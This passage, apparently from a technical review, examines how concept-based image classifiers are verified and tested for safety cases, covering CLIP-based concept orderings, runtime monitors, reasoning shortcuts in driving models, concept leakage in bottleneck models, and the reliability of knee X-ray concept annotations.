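For both classes, the violations were smaller with A2 than with A1 for every ordering, and smaller again overall with A3. Among the truck orderings with A1 and A2, "rectangular > patterned" had the lowest violation, while "wheels > colored-eyes" had a high one. The A3 boxes differed in which orderings they violated. Only three boxes, two for trucks and one for cars, violated no ordering. Each of these contained a single input, so proving an ordering for the box amounts to calculating the two scores at that input.

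The A2 box lies inside the A1 box by construction, so its largest violation can never exceed that of the A1 box. The same applies to the box around any group of images taken from A1. A2 was expected to do better because the classifier is right on those images, but testing whether correct labels or shared neuron patterns matter would require comparing these boxes with boxes around equally many images drawn at random.

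The size of ε is also hard to judge because it equals the length of the embedding z times the difference between the two cosine similarities. A long embedding can therefore give a larger violation than a short one with the same similarities.

CLIP did no better when the team verified it as a classifier itself, using boxes that extended 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations on either side of a class's mean embedding. The solver found a counterexample to every ordering even in the smallest box, where the violation was about 0.3. It grew to about 6 in the largest.

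To show that these boxes contain realistic inputs, the team generated pictures from the mean embedding for "car", and the pictures had recognisable features of cars. But the mean is only the centre of the box. If the 512 numbers in an embedding were independent and normally distributed, only about one car image in 20 billion would have all of them within 2 standard deviations of their means. In real embeddings the numbers are correlated, so the share will be higher, but the box may still leave out most real car images and include many points that match no image.

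### What a proof would cover

The boxes for the ResNet18 have the same two faults. They contain combinations that no photograph produces, as in the example with two numbers, and they leave out some real photographs. A class has about 2,100 training images on average. If that many images define a box and the 512 numbers vary independently, a new image of the same class has a 39% chance of falling outside the box in at least one dimension. Correlation probably lowers this figure, but a safety case would have to report how many new images the box contains.

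A proof holds for every photograph whose representation lies in the box, but a counterexample may not correspond to any photograph. Mangal and colleagues attribute many of the violations to such noise in the region. They conclude that the orderings hold only in small regions, and say that describing realistic inputs mathematically is an important open problem.

Even a proof for a good region would depend on CLIP's directions matching what people mean by the words. According to the paper, the verification is sound only with respect to the scores it uses.

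Mangal and colleagues also show two images on which the two spaces disagree. CLIP classified a photograph of a plane correctly, but the ResNet18 labelled it "ship". When the team mapped the ResNet18's representation into CLIP's space and classified it there, the result was also "ship". The same happened with an image of a ship, which became "frog". The team presents these cases as evidence that the alignment is imperfect, but a useful map should also produce them, because its purpose is to reveal what the ResNet18 represents, including mistakes that a perfect match with CLIP would hide.

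Even with a good map, a proof would establish only that wheels can be read from the classifier's representation, as a good probe score would. The classifier might still output "truck" without using that information.

### Locating errors with the same orderings

Several of the same researchers then measured how often the orderings hold instead of proving them. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ResNet18 classifier, CLIP and RIVAL10 dataset. An 18-by-18 table compares every attribute with every other, and each cell gives the share of images that obey one ordering.

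The team first tried to find which part of the ResNet18 caused an error. Its encoder turns the image into an inner representation, and its head, the last layer, turns that representation into a label. The ResNet18 mislabelled 163 test images, of which CLIP labelled 145 correctly. For these 145, the team mapped the ResNet18's representation into CLIP's space and classified it there. They attributed the error to the encoder if the result was wrong (61 images) and to the head if it was right (84 images).

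They tested the method by damaging the network on purpose:

| Damaged part | Errors blamed on the encoder | Errors blamed on the head |
|---|---|---|
| Every convolutional layer of the encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
| Head | 101 | 4,571 |
| Third block of the encoder only | 1,183 | 3,064 |

The method works when the damage affects the whole encoder or the head. When the damage affects only one block of the encoder, the method attributes 72% of the errors to the head. Some of the 84 "head errors" in the undamaged network may therefore come from the encoder, and retraining only the head would not fix those errors.

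For trucks, Hu and colleagues compared the tables for mislabelled and correctly labelled images. The average difference per cell was 0.115 for encoder errors and 0.077 for head errors. They attribute the larger difference to the encoder violating more orderings, but there were only 8 encoder errors and 14 head errors among the trucks. With 8 images, one image changes a cell by 0.125, which is more than the average difference. Sampling noise alone would make the encoder average about 1.3 times the head average, and the observed ratio is 1.5.

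The largest differences, between 0.25 and 0.45, occurred in ten of the truck orderings, eight of which involve wheels or text. A developer could, for example, try adding training images of trucks with visible wheels or lettering. The study left retraining to future work.

### Orderings as an alarm

Like the body-part rule, an ordering can also serve as an alarm while the classifier is in use. Hu and colleagues built a monitor that compares the orderings in a new image with two stored tables, one from correct outputs and one from faulty ones. The monitor raises an alarm if the orderings overlap more with the table from faulty outputs. They tested it on ordinary misclassifications and on adversarial images, which contain small deliberate changes meant to fool the classifier.

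| Type of fault | Faulty images flagged | Other images passed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD attack, limit on each pixel | 67.8% | 79.2% |
| FAB attack | 68.3% | 95.0% |
| FGSM attack | 74.0% | 94.3% |
| Mixture of attacks | 63.1% | 84.7% |
| PGD attack, limit on the total change | 9.7% | 91.7% |
| Ordinary misclassifications | 16.3% | 95.1% |

The 9.7% matters little because the ResNet18 remained 96.3% accurate under that attack. The more important figure, 16.3%, conflicts with the study's introduction, which claims a detection accuracy of about 80% for both types of fault. It also conflicts with the results for individual classes, which range from 50% to 100% and so cannot average 16.3% under any weighting. The study does not explain the difference. The class results are also unreliable, because the test contained only about 41 misclassified images, or about four per class.

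If the overall figures are right, the monitor flagged about 7 of the 41 errors and about 59 of the 1,209 correct outputs, so only about one alarm in ten was justified.

Running CLIP alongside the classifier and raising an alarm whenever they disagree would do much better on these images. It would catch at least 145 of the classifier's 163 errors, because CLIP labels those images correctly, and CLIP's accuracy implies only about 42 false alarms. Hu and colleagues reject this option because CLIP needs too much computation in use, whereas their monitor needs only the learned map and the stored tables.

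For a car, either approach would need a better vision-language model. Hu and colleagues found that their version of CLIP kept an accuracy of only 14.8% under changes such as altered brightness. If CLIP's embeddings change that much in different light, they are a poor standard for judging another network's concepts on the road.

### Concepts as a guide to testing

A wrong concept score does less harm if it only influences which images people look at. *CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) uses the same kind of map into CLIP's space to choose which unlabelled images to label for a test. For each concept, it estimates from the training images how often the network fails when the concept is present. It combines this failure ratio with other signals, such as the network's uncertainty, in a simple statistical model that ranks the images.

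On three networks and datasets, including ImageNet, the method found on average 18.3% more distinct faults than existing methods for the same number of selected images. The concept signal is one of several the method uses, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to it. The fault counts are estimates, made by grouping similar failures.

*Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) proposes a larger workflow for aerospace and other safety-critical systems, in which engineers turn written requirements into formal rules and a vision-language model checks them on images. In the paper's example, a rover has to keep moving along a path until it reaches a traffic cone. A statement such as "the rover has encountered the cone" counts as true if CLIP's similarity score for it is above 0.4, so the method relies on a threshold, which the orderings avoided. Mavridou and colleagues do not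 evaluate the workflow, and they acknowledge that vision-language models still struggle with complex spatial relationships, which many driving requirements depend on.

### Erasing a concept to see whether it matters

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, address whether the classifier uses a concept, which the orderings left open. They remove concepts from an image's representation and observe the resulting label. One of their methods makes the smallest change that sets the removed concepts' scores to zero and leaves the other concept scores unchanged.

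A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of concepts whose removal changes the label. An abductive explanation is a smallest set that preserves the label when all other listed concepts are removed. The search for these sets covered five models, with 150 to 300 concepts per model, and used both RIVAL10 and a collection of satellite images.

CLIP's image and text embeddings are known to occupy separate parts of the space, so an image's similarity to a caption partly reflects this gap, which could distort the earlier orderings. Canizales and colleagues also correct for this by subtracting the average from each kind of embedding before comparing them.

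In most cases, ten or fewer explanations covered all the images studied for a given behaviour, such as correctly labelling cats. Many explanations mixed relevant and irrelevant concepts. For some images that CLIP correctly labelled "ship", one of the most common explanations combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage". "Sausage" may appear because its text direction represents the concept poorly, rather than because the classifier associates sausages with ships.

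To save computation, the search assumes that restoring an erased concept never changes the label away from the original one. In the paper's tests of abductive explanations, this assumption held in 99% of checks for one behaviour but only 53% for another. For the second behaviour, a "sufficient" set of concepts that preserved the label on its own often failed to preserve it once a few other concepts were restored. The paper's contrastive explanations do not depend on this assumption.

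For some correctly labelled images of deer, "forest" alone was an abductive explanation, meaning that removing every other listed concept did not change the label. The representation may still have contained deer features that were not on the list. The orderings for deer compare attributes such as ears and horns with attributes such as wheels, so a classifier could satisfy all of them and still depend on the forest.

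## Models that give the right answer from the wrong concepts

Unlike the deer classifier, a concept bottleneck model can compute a label only from its concept outputs. But it can still reach the right label from wrong concepts, or from outputs that encode more than the concepts they are named for. A driving model may classify a pedestrian as a red light and stop correctly every time. A "triangle" output may encode which triangular sign is in the image, and a "red border" output may respond to the white centre that usually comes with the border. Tests of the final label can miss all these errors, and concept recall and precision reliably catch only the pedestrian error.

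### A pedestrian reported as a red light

Suppose a driving model detects two concepts, "red light" and "pedestrian", and then applies a fixed rule: stop if at least one of them is present, otherwise go. In training it receives the correct actions but no concept labels. The model in this table has learned the two concepts the wrong way round:

| Scene | True (red light, pedestrian) | Predicted | Correct action | Model's action | Correct action, ambulance | Model's action, ambulance |
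|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | go | go | go | go |
| Red light only | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | stop | stop | go | stop |
| Pedestrian only | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | stop | stop | stop | **go** |
| Both | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | stop | stop | stop | stop |

Under the ordinary rule, every action is right. If the four scenes are equally frequent, recall and precision are 50% for each concept. More training scenes of the same kind would not help, because the model already fits the actions perfectly.

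*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato et al., 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a set of learned concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but differs from the intended concepts. In the paper's example of the harm this can do, a developer takes a concept detector that mistakes pedestrians for red lights and reuses it in an ambulance. The ambulance is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, so it drives on when a pedestrian is in the road.

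Experiments with handwritten digits show that this failure can be almost complete. The models learned to add two digits from training labels that gave only the sum. The training set contained 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. One type of model reached an F1 score of 99.3% for the sums but only 0.2% for the digits.

### Counting the shortcuts before training

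A developer can count the possible shortcuts in the driving example without training a model. Each of the four true concept vectors can turn into any of four predicted ones, which gives 4⁴ = 256 possible maps. To get every action right, the model has to map (0, 0) to itself, since no other vector leads to "go". It can map each of the other three to any of the three vectors that lead to "stop". So 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps fit the actions, of which one is the intended map and 26 are shortcuts. In general,

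number of fitting maps = product of n(c) over all true concept vectors c

where n(c) is the number of concept vectors that lead to the same action as c.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) contains a version of the formula that also raises each n(c) to the power n(c). This must be a slip, because it gives 19,683 for the example, when only 256 maps exist. The paper's general definition gives 27.

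The same method shows how different changes to the training affect the count:

| Training | Fitting maps |
|---|---|
| Actions only, all four scenes | 27 |
| Actions only, no scene with both a red light and a pedestrian | 36 |
| Actions and concept labels for "pedestrian" | 4 |
| Actions under both the ordinary and the ambulance rule | 4 |
| Actions and concept labels for both concepts | 1 |
| Actions only, each output can depend only on its own concept | 1 |

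The ambulance rule helps as much as labels for "pedestrian" do, because in an emergency the correct action depends on the pedestrian alone. The three remaining shortcuts get the red light wrong only when a pedestrian is present, so they cause no wrong action under either rule.

Marconato and colleagues found the same effect in another digit experiment using DeepProbLog, a system that combines a neural network with logical rules. Its F1 score for the digits was 0.0% when it learned only sums, 37.6% when it learned only products and 99.8% when it learned both.

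They also tested the restriction in the last row of the table. When the training set contained every pair of digits, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models that had learned the sums almost perfectly used a shortcut. None did after the team made each output depend only on its own digit. But the models in the experiment with even and odd pairs already had this restriction, so the restriction is not enough when the training set lacks many combinations. It is also hard to impose on road scenes. A developer can cut a picture of two digits in half, but a network that detects red lights receives an image that can also contain pedestrians.

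For larger tasks, Bortolotti and colleagues wrote a program that counts the maps with an automated solver. The program needs rules that assign exactly one label to every concept vector. In their tests, it counted only maps in which each output depends on one true concept. Even with every combination of bits in the training set, it found 6 fitting maps for the rule "all three bits are 1" and 24 for "an odd number of the three bits are 1", including the intended map in each case. The program works for every task in their benchmark except BDD-OIA, the one with real road scenes.

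A quicker check is to look for concepts that a developer could swap without changing the rules. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces reasoning shortcuts to such symmetries. For example, swapping "red light" and "pedestrian" does not change the stopping rule, so a model that learns only from the actions can fit them equally well with the two concepts reversed.

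### Action and concept scores in real road scenes

BDD-OIA is a public collection of dashcam images with labels for four actions (forward, stop, left and right) and 21 concepts, such as "red light", "obstacle" and "road clear". It has 16,082 training images and 4,572 test images.

Marconato and colleagues chose DeepProbLog for this task because its outputs always obey the traffic rules that the developer writes down. Its network assigns a probability to every concept vector c for an image x, and the rules turn these into probabilities for the actions y:

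p(y | x) = sum over all c of u(y | c) × p(c | x)

If the rules allow exactly one combination of actions for a concept vector c, u(y | c) is 1 for that combination and 0 for all others. Training can therefore raise the probability of the right combination by favouring any concept vector that leads to it.

The table gives average F1 scores on the test images, in percent:

| Model and training | Actions | Concepts |
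|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepProbLog, actions and entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| DeepProbLog, actions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| DeepProbLog, actions, concept labels and entropy term | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept labels only, rules applied afterwards | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| Concept bottleneck model with extra unnamed concepts | 70.8 | 62.1 |

The entropy term pushes the model to predict each concept as present about half the time, which discourages it from relying on only a few concepts.

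The 39.4% is best compared with about 60%, the most that even the models with concept labels achieve. The 20-point gap does not prove a reasoning shortcut in the strict sense, because an action score of 71.4% is far from a perfect fit. A table of true against predicted concept vectors provides stronger evidence. For some actions, the model trained without concept labels mapped every true vector to the same predicted one, so an engineer reading its outputs would get the same explanation in all of these scenes.

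Concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points but lowered the action score by 3. Correct concepts do not always lead to correct actions in BDD-OIA, because its concept labels and actions do not always agree. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) gives examples of images labelled with both "move forward" and "stop", and of pedestrians who have no label because they did not cause the car to stop. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows an image labelled "traffic light is green" in which no traffic light is visible. A low concept score on this dataset therefore partly reflects disagreement about what the labels mean.

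Models built since then still do much worse on some concepts than on others. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an overall F1 of 0.551 for the explanations in BDD-OIA, but a mean F1 across explanation classes of only 0.384. Such a gap arises when a model does well on frequent explanations and badly on rare ones. Neither average shows the score for "pedestrian", so a safety case should report it separately.

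### The same rules in simulated scenes

A tester cannot choose which concepts appear together in real photographs, so Bortolotti and colleagues built SDD-OIA, a simulated version with the same actions, concepts and rules. Their program selects actions, then concepts that lead to those actions, and renders a traffic scene with those concepts. They also tested the models under the ambulance rule.

Besides recall and precision, they measure concept collapse:

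collapse = 1 − p / m

where m is the number of different concept vectors that are true of at least one test scene and p is the number that the model predicts at least once. In the driving example, a model that reports only a red light in every "stop" scene uses two of the four vectors, so its collapse is 0.5. The model that swaps the two concepts uses all four and has a collapse of 0. Low collapse is thus no protection against a swap, which only a comparison of true and predicted concepts can reveal.

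| Model | Actions, F1 | Concepts, F1 | Collapse | Actions under the ambulance rule, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Plain network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Classifier built on CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic to reward a network for satisfying the rules. Only the concept bottleneck model received concept labels, and these covered only about 700 examples and nine of the concepts.

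The plain network has the best action score and loses half of it under the ambulance rule. Its concept score of 0.44 fits the idea that wrong concepts cause trouble when the rules change, but the other rows do not. The model with the best concept score did worst under the new rule, and the model with the worst concept score did best. This is a poor test of the idea, since the five models differ in much more than their concepts and the scores for the last two come from concept probes that Bortolotti and colleagues consider unreliable. Still, the table does not support the claim that a higher average concept score makes a model safer in new conditions. The confusion that matters in the ambulance is between pedestrians and something else, and an average over all the concepts is a poor measure of it.

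In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026), a vision-language model recognises the concepts in SDD-OIA and a separate step applies the rules. The model's concept accuracy was 0% at first, which suggests that a scene counted only if every concept was right. Training on concept labels raised this accuracy to 37.33% on ordinary test scenes and 31.92% on unfamiliar ones. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the concepts, accuracy on the actions fell, so correct rules do not make up for concepts that the model cannot recognise.

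### Extra information in a number between 0 and 1

Concept labels rule out a swap, but unrounded outputs can still leak extra information to the label predictor. Suppose the "triangle" output is 0.9 for every roadwork sign and 0.7 for every yield sign. Both values count as a detected triangle, so concept accuracy is 100%. But the label predictor can distinguish the two signs using this output alone, without relying on the construction-site symbol. Costa de Araujo and colleagues rounded their outputs to prevent this leakage.

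Information theory offers a way to measure it. For a concept k with true value cₖ and output ĉₖ,

leakage(k) = I(ĉₖ ; y | cₖ)

This is the information, in bits, that the output gives about the label y to someone who already knows whether the concept is present. If a test contains only roadwork and yield signs, in equal numbers, the "triangle" output in the example leaks 1 bit. After rounding, the output is always 1 and leaks nothing. Replacing y with another concept measures leakage between concepts. The calculation has to treat concepts one at a time, because the full list of true concepts already determines the sign, so the measured leakage would always be zero.

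Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, show that leakage can occur even if the concept predictor never sees the task labels. They trained it to detect two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. They then froze it and trained a second network to predict from its two outputs whether a digit was odd or even. The second network reached 69% accuracy, although a predictor given the true concept labels could do no better than 50%, because those labels would be 0 for every image.

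The outputs were informative because they depended on how much each digit resembled a 4 or a 5. Both outputs were strongly correlated with the direction in which the images varied most (correlations of −0.72 and −0.67), and position along that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. An engineer who saw only the 69% result might conclude that the concepts "4" and "5" help to identify odd numbers, although the data contain no 4s or 5s.

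In another of their experiments, three independent concepts indicate whether the numbers x, y and z are positive, and the label indicates whether at least two of them are. The bottleneck has outputs for x and y only. In half of all cases, exactly one of these two numbers is positive, so the label depends on z. With the true concepts for x and y, the best possible AUC is 0.875. The model reached 0.999, so its outputs for x and y must have carried information about z.

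### X-ray grades from a single concept

The same comparison works on real images. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used 36,369 knee X-rays with a grade for the severity of arthritis and ten medical concepts. They trained each model with only one concept in the bottleneck, repeated this for all ten, and compared the results with a model that received the true value of that concept. The table shows the typical error in the grade (root mean square error, so lower is better):

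| Model | One concept, best | One concept, worst | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

In joint training, which adjusts the concept and label predictors together, the choice of concept in the bottleneck hardly affected the error. For the tenth concept, the error in predicting the grade was 0.44 with the model's own concept output and 0.80 with the concept's true value. The model's output must therefore contain information about the grade beyond the concept itself.

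Margeloiu and colleagues describe the sequential models as similar to the model with true values, but the sequential models had lower error for nine of the ten concepts and equal error for the other. These differences are much smaller than those for joint training. They are consistent with Mahinpei and colleagues' finding that separate training reduces leakage without eliminating it.

Testers can apply this check to any concept bottleneck model with labelled concepts. They train one label predictor on the true concepts and another on the model's outputs, then compare the two on new images. If the predictor trained on the model's outputs does clearly better, that indicates leakage. If it does worse, the model may still leak, because errors in recognising concepts can outweigh the gain from leaked information. With all ten concepts, for example, the joint model did much worse than the model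 with true values (0.42 versus 0.16), even though the results with one concept show that joint training causes leakage.

### Measuring what one concept reveals about another

*Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) develops two measures of leakage between concepts. It shows that two concept bottleneck models can have the same label and concept accuracy while the correlations between their concept outputs differ greatly, so accuracy cannot replace such measures.

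For every pair of concepts i and j, testers train a small network to predict the true value of j from the model's output for i, and record its AUC as π̂ᵢⱼ. They do the same with the true value of i as the input, which gives πᵢⱼ. With k concepts, the oracle impurity score is

OIS = (2 / k) × √( sum over all i and j of (π̂ᵢⱼ − πᵢⱼ)² )

The score is 0 if each output is exactly as informative about every concept as the true value would be, and it cannot exceed 1. Subtracting πᵢⱼ avoids penalizing a model for real correlations between concepts. For example, a construction-site symbol predicts a triangular shape on German signs.

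Mahinpei and colleagues also trained a model with outputs for all three of their concepts. Each output predicted the other two concepts with an AUC above 0.6. The concepts are independent, so their true values would give an AUC of 0.5. If these six AUCs were all exactly 0.6 and each output predicted its own concept perfectly, the score would be (2/3) × √(6 × 0.1²) = 0.16.

Information about a concept can also be spread over several outputs that each reveal little alone. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose the niche impurity score to detect this. For each concept, testers exclude all outputs whose correlation with it exceeds a threshold, then try to predict the concept from the rest. They average the AUC over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A score near 0.5 means that the remaining outputs predict the concepts no better than chance, and a score of 1 means that they predict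 them perfectly.

A model without leakage can score slightly above 0.5. If an output has a correlation of 0.9 with its own concept, it is among the remaining outputs at thresholds above 0.9, and this alone can raise the score to about 0.55. Testers should therefore compare the score with that of a model they know has no leakage. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses both scores to measure leakage.

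### Red borders that come with white centres

The impurity scores are weaker when two concepts nearly always occur together, as red borders and white centres do on German traffic signs. The 43 classes in the German dataset divide as follows:

| | Red border | No red border |
|---|---|---|
| White main colour | 28 | 4 |
| Other main colour | 0 | 11 |

The four white signs without a red border mark the end of a speed limit or of a ban on overtaking.

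Suppose a "red border" output responds to white and ignores the border. If all classes have equally many test images, it still scores well, with a recall of 100% and a precision of 28/32 = 87.5%. For these two concepts alone, its oracle impurity score is only 0.15, about the same as in the example of mild leakage. It predicts red borders with an AUC of 0.87 instead of 1, and white with an AUC of 1 instead of 0.94. These differences are small because true red borders already predict white well.

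Testing on the four white signs without a red border immediately exposes the fault, because the output detects a border on all of them. Costa de Araujo and colleagues show one such error on a sign that ends an 80 km/h limit. They suspect the dark background caused it, but the white centre could also be the cause.

Testing on the German dataset cannot reveal some other faults. For example, an output for "red border" that requires both a red border and a white centre is right on all 43 classes, because every sign in the dataset with a red border also has a white centre. Photographs of Swedish and Polish warning signs, which have a red border and a yellow centre, would expose the fault. A developer could also recolour German signs by computer, but the model might then react to the editing rather than the colour.

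When two concepts are correlated, testers should report results separately for each of the four combinations of the concepts being present or absent, not a single recall over all images. If a combination has no images, testers cannot tell from the dataset whether the model distinguishes the two concepts.

Testers can also break the correlation by changing a part of the image that should not matter. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) alters images and checks whether a concept's detector responds to changes outside the concept's region. In a test with simple images of two objects, the models looked clean on both impurity scores but differed clearly in how they responded to the altered images. The impurity scores compare outputs only with true concepts, so they don't measure which part of the image an output depends on. For traffic signs, a tester could repaint the centre,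 leave the border alone, and count how often the "red border" output changes.

Heat maps that mark the important pixels are a less reliable guide. Margeloiu and colleagues found that the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and the maps for "leg colour" missed the legs, under both joint and independent training. The models may be using the wrong parts of the image, but the researchers also suspect that existing heat-map methods are unsuitable for concept bottleneck models.

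It is sometimes reasonable for a model to use correlations between concepts. If a branch hides the corner of a roadwork sign, the red border and the symbol are good evidence that the sign is triangular. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) finds that correcting concepts by hand improves the label more when the concepts are strongly correlated. But if the model infers the triangle from the symbol, its triangle output is not independent evidence of the shape, and a safety case should not count the two detections as separate confirmations of the sign.

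### What the remedies cost

Rounding concept outputs to 0 or 1 removes most of the room for extra information, but Costa de Araujo and colleagues attribute most of their loss in accuracy to it. Some extra information can also still get through. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about the images. A traffic-sign model with 43 rounded outputs can pass on up to 43 bits, and identifying one of 43 classes takes fewer than 6. The label predictor can therefore learn to recognise a sign from errors that the concept predictor consistently makes on it.

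Independent training raises the error less, from 0.42 to 0.44 on the X-rays with all ten concepts. The label predictor learns from true concepts, so it never learns what small differences in the concept predictor's outputs reveal. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only one of the three training methods whose models work as intended. The concept predictor's outputs may still contain extra information, so they remain unsuitable as training data for another component.

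A developer can also give the label predictor a side channel, meaning extra outputs without names, hoping that additional information will go there instead of into the named concepts. On BDD-OIA, the model with a side channel had the best concept score (62.1%) and nearly the best action score (70.8%). But its label predictor is learned, so it lacks DeepProbLog's guarantee that the actions obey the traffic rules. The named concepts also no longer account for the whole decision. In the example with x, y and z, Mahinpei and colleagues added an unnamed output for the missing concept. The output did not reliably learn that concept, and it sometimes carried information about the named ones. A tester could measure how much the decision depends on a side channel by holding its outputs constant and checking how far the accuracy falls.

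Concept labels are the most dependable remedy for reasoning shortcuts, but they take a lot of work to produce. Labelling every concept in every BDD-OIA training image requires 337,722 entries, and using them lowered the action score by about 3 points. In the driving example, labels for "pedestrian" alone reduced the 27 fitting maps to 4, and none of the remaining shortcuts was dangerous in the ambulance. These counts suggest that a safety engineer can reduce the work by first labelling the concepts whose confusion would do the most harm under any rule the system may have to follow. In the experiment with even and odd digits, though, DeepProbLog still scored 0.1% on the digits when some concept labels were the only remedy. Its score rose to 96.2% only when training also included the entropy term and image reconstruction.

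Some researchers would rather keep the leakage. *Position: In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that the evidence that leakage makes models harder to interpret is often inconclusive, and that removing it makes models impractical when the list of concepts is incomplete. The example with x, y and z supports the second point, since without leakage the model could not have exceeded an AUC of 0.875. For a safety case, whether to keep the leakage depends on what the developer wants to claim. A developer who keeps it can still cite the label's accuracy, but can no longer claim that the model produced the label because of the named concepts.

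## A knee X-ray grader and the reliability of concept labels

Concept recall, concept precision and the leakage measures all compare a model's outputs with annotated concepts, so they are only as reliable as the annotations. Anyone can check whether a type of traffic sign has a red border, but medical findings are matters of degree, and experts often disagree about them. The best-known medical example is the knee X-ray grader that Koh and colleagues used to introduce concept bottleneck models in 2020.

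### Ten findings and a grade

Koh and colleagues cite examples from 2009 of models that predict human-understandable attributes before the label. They contributed a simple way to apply this older idea to almost any network, and they studied what happens when someone corrects the predicted concepts by hand.

Their X-rays, which Margeloiu and colleagues later used to test for leakage, come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative and show the knees of 4,172 patients at up to five visits. No patient appears in both the training and the test set. The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of the severity of arthritis that runs from 0 to 4. The team merged grades 0 and 1, which left a scale from 0 to 3. The ten concepts are:

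- joint space narrowing on the inner and outer side of the knee (two concepts)
- bone spurs on the thigh bone and the shin bone, on each side (four)
- sclerosis, a hardening of the bone, in the same four places (four)

Radiologists record how severe each finding is, so these concepts are severity scores rather than binary labels. The team rescaled each one to a standard deviation of 1. On this scale, the bottleneck models' typical error was about 0.53, compared with 0.68 for concept probes on a plain network and about 1 for always guessing the average.

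The typical error in the grade was 0.42 to 0.44 for the bottleneck models and 0.44 for the plain network. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy here, but it nearly tripled the errors in Costa de Araujo and colleagues' traffic-sign classifier. One likely reason is that radiologists use these findings to determine the grade.

### Correcting a finding by hand

A radiologist who notices that the model has mistaken an image artefact for a bone spur can overwrite that one output. The label predictor f then recalculates the grade with the corrected value cⱼ in place of the predicted ĉⱼ:

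ŷ = f(ĉ₁, …, cⱼ, …, ĉₖ)

Koh and colleagues copied the correct values from the annotations, and no radiologist took part in the experiment. They started with the finding whose correction had helped most on separate validation images. Correcting two findings reduced the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

This is a large gain, but a radiologist who supplies two of the findings that define the grade has already done much of the grading. The team suggests that a radiologist and a model together might do better than either alone, but says that only studies with people could show this.

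Correction can also make the grade worse. When training gave the concepts very little weight, replacing all the concept outputs with annotated values slightly increased the error, because the outputs no longer represented the concepts they were named after. Koh and colleagues conclude that label and concept accuracy are not enough to predict whether correction will work. A developer who cites correction as a safety measure has to test it directly.

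Later medical studies also found gains of very different sizes. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), replacing wrong concepts with true ones raised the AUC for cancer diagnosis by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. The experiment assumes the doctor knows which concepts are wrong, so the gains in a clinic would probably be smaller.

Some developers train models specifically so that corrections do less harm. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, show why this goal is risky. They measure how each correction changes the model's loss, and average the increases (harm) and the decreases (useful gain) separately:

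loss after correction = loss before correction + harm − useful gain

Suppose four corrections change the loss by +0.2, +0.1, −0.3 and −0.4. The harm is 0.3/4 = 0.075 and the useful gain is 0.7/4 = 0.175, so correction lowers the average loss by 0.1. If each change is half as large for a second model, its harm is also halved, but correction lowers its average loss by only 0.05.

Lai and colleagues found this pattern in breast ultrasound. They compared models trained to limit the worst outcome of a correction with models that had the same starting predictions but were trained on the average outcome. In all 21 comparisons, training for the worst case reduced harm but reduced useful gain by more. A safety case that reports the harm from corrections should therefore also report the gain.

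### Findings on which readers disagree

The values treated as correct in the knee experiment are readers' judgements. Two readers assessed the overall grade and the joint space narrowing, and a third settled some of their disagreements. For the other eight concepts, the dataset has only one reader's judgement.

Many of the zeros are default values. The project's readers assessed bone spurs and sclerosis only in patients who had a grade of 2 or more in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues followed an earlier analysis and entered zero for everyone else. But *Incidence and related risk factors of radiographic knee osteoarthritis* defines grade 1 as "possible osteophytes only", and osteophytes are bone spurs. Some of the zeros may therefore belong to knees in which a reader suspected a spur.

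Researchers usually report agreement between readers as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the readers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. A weighted kappa also accounts for how far apart the two grades are.

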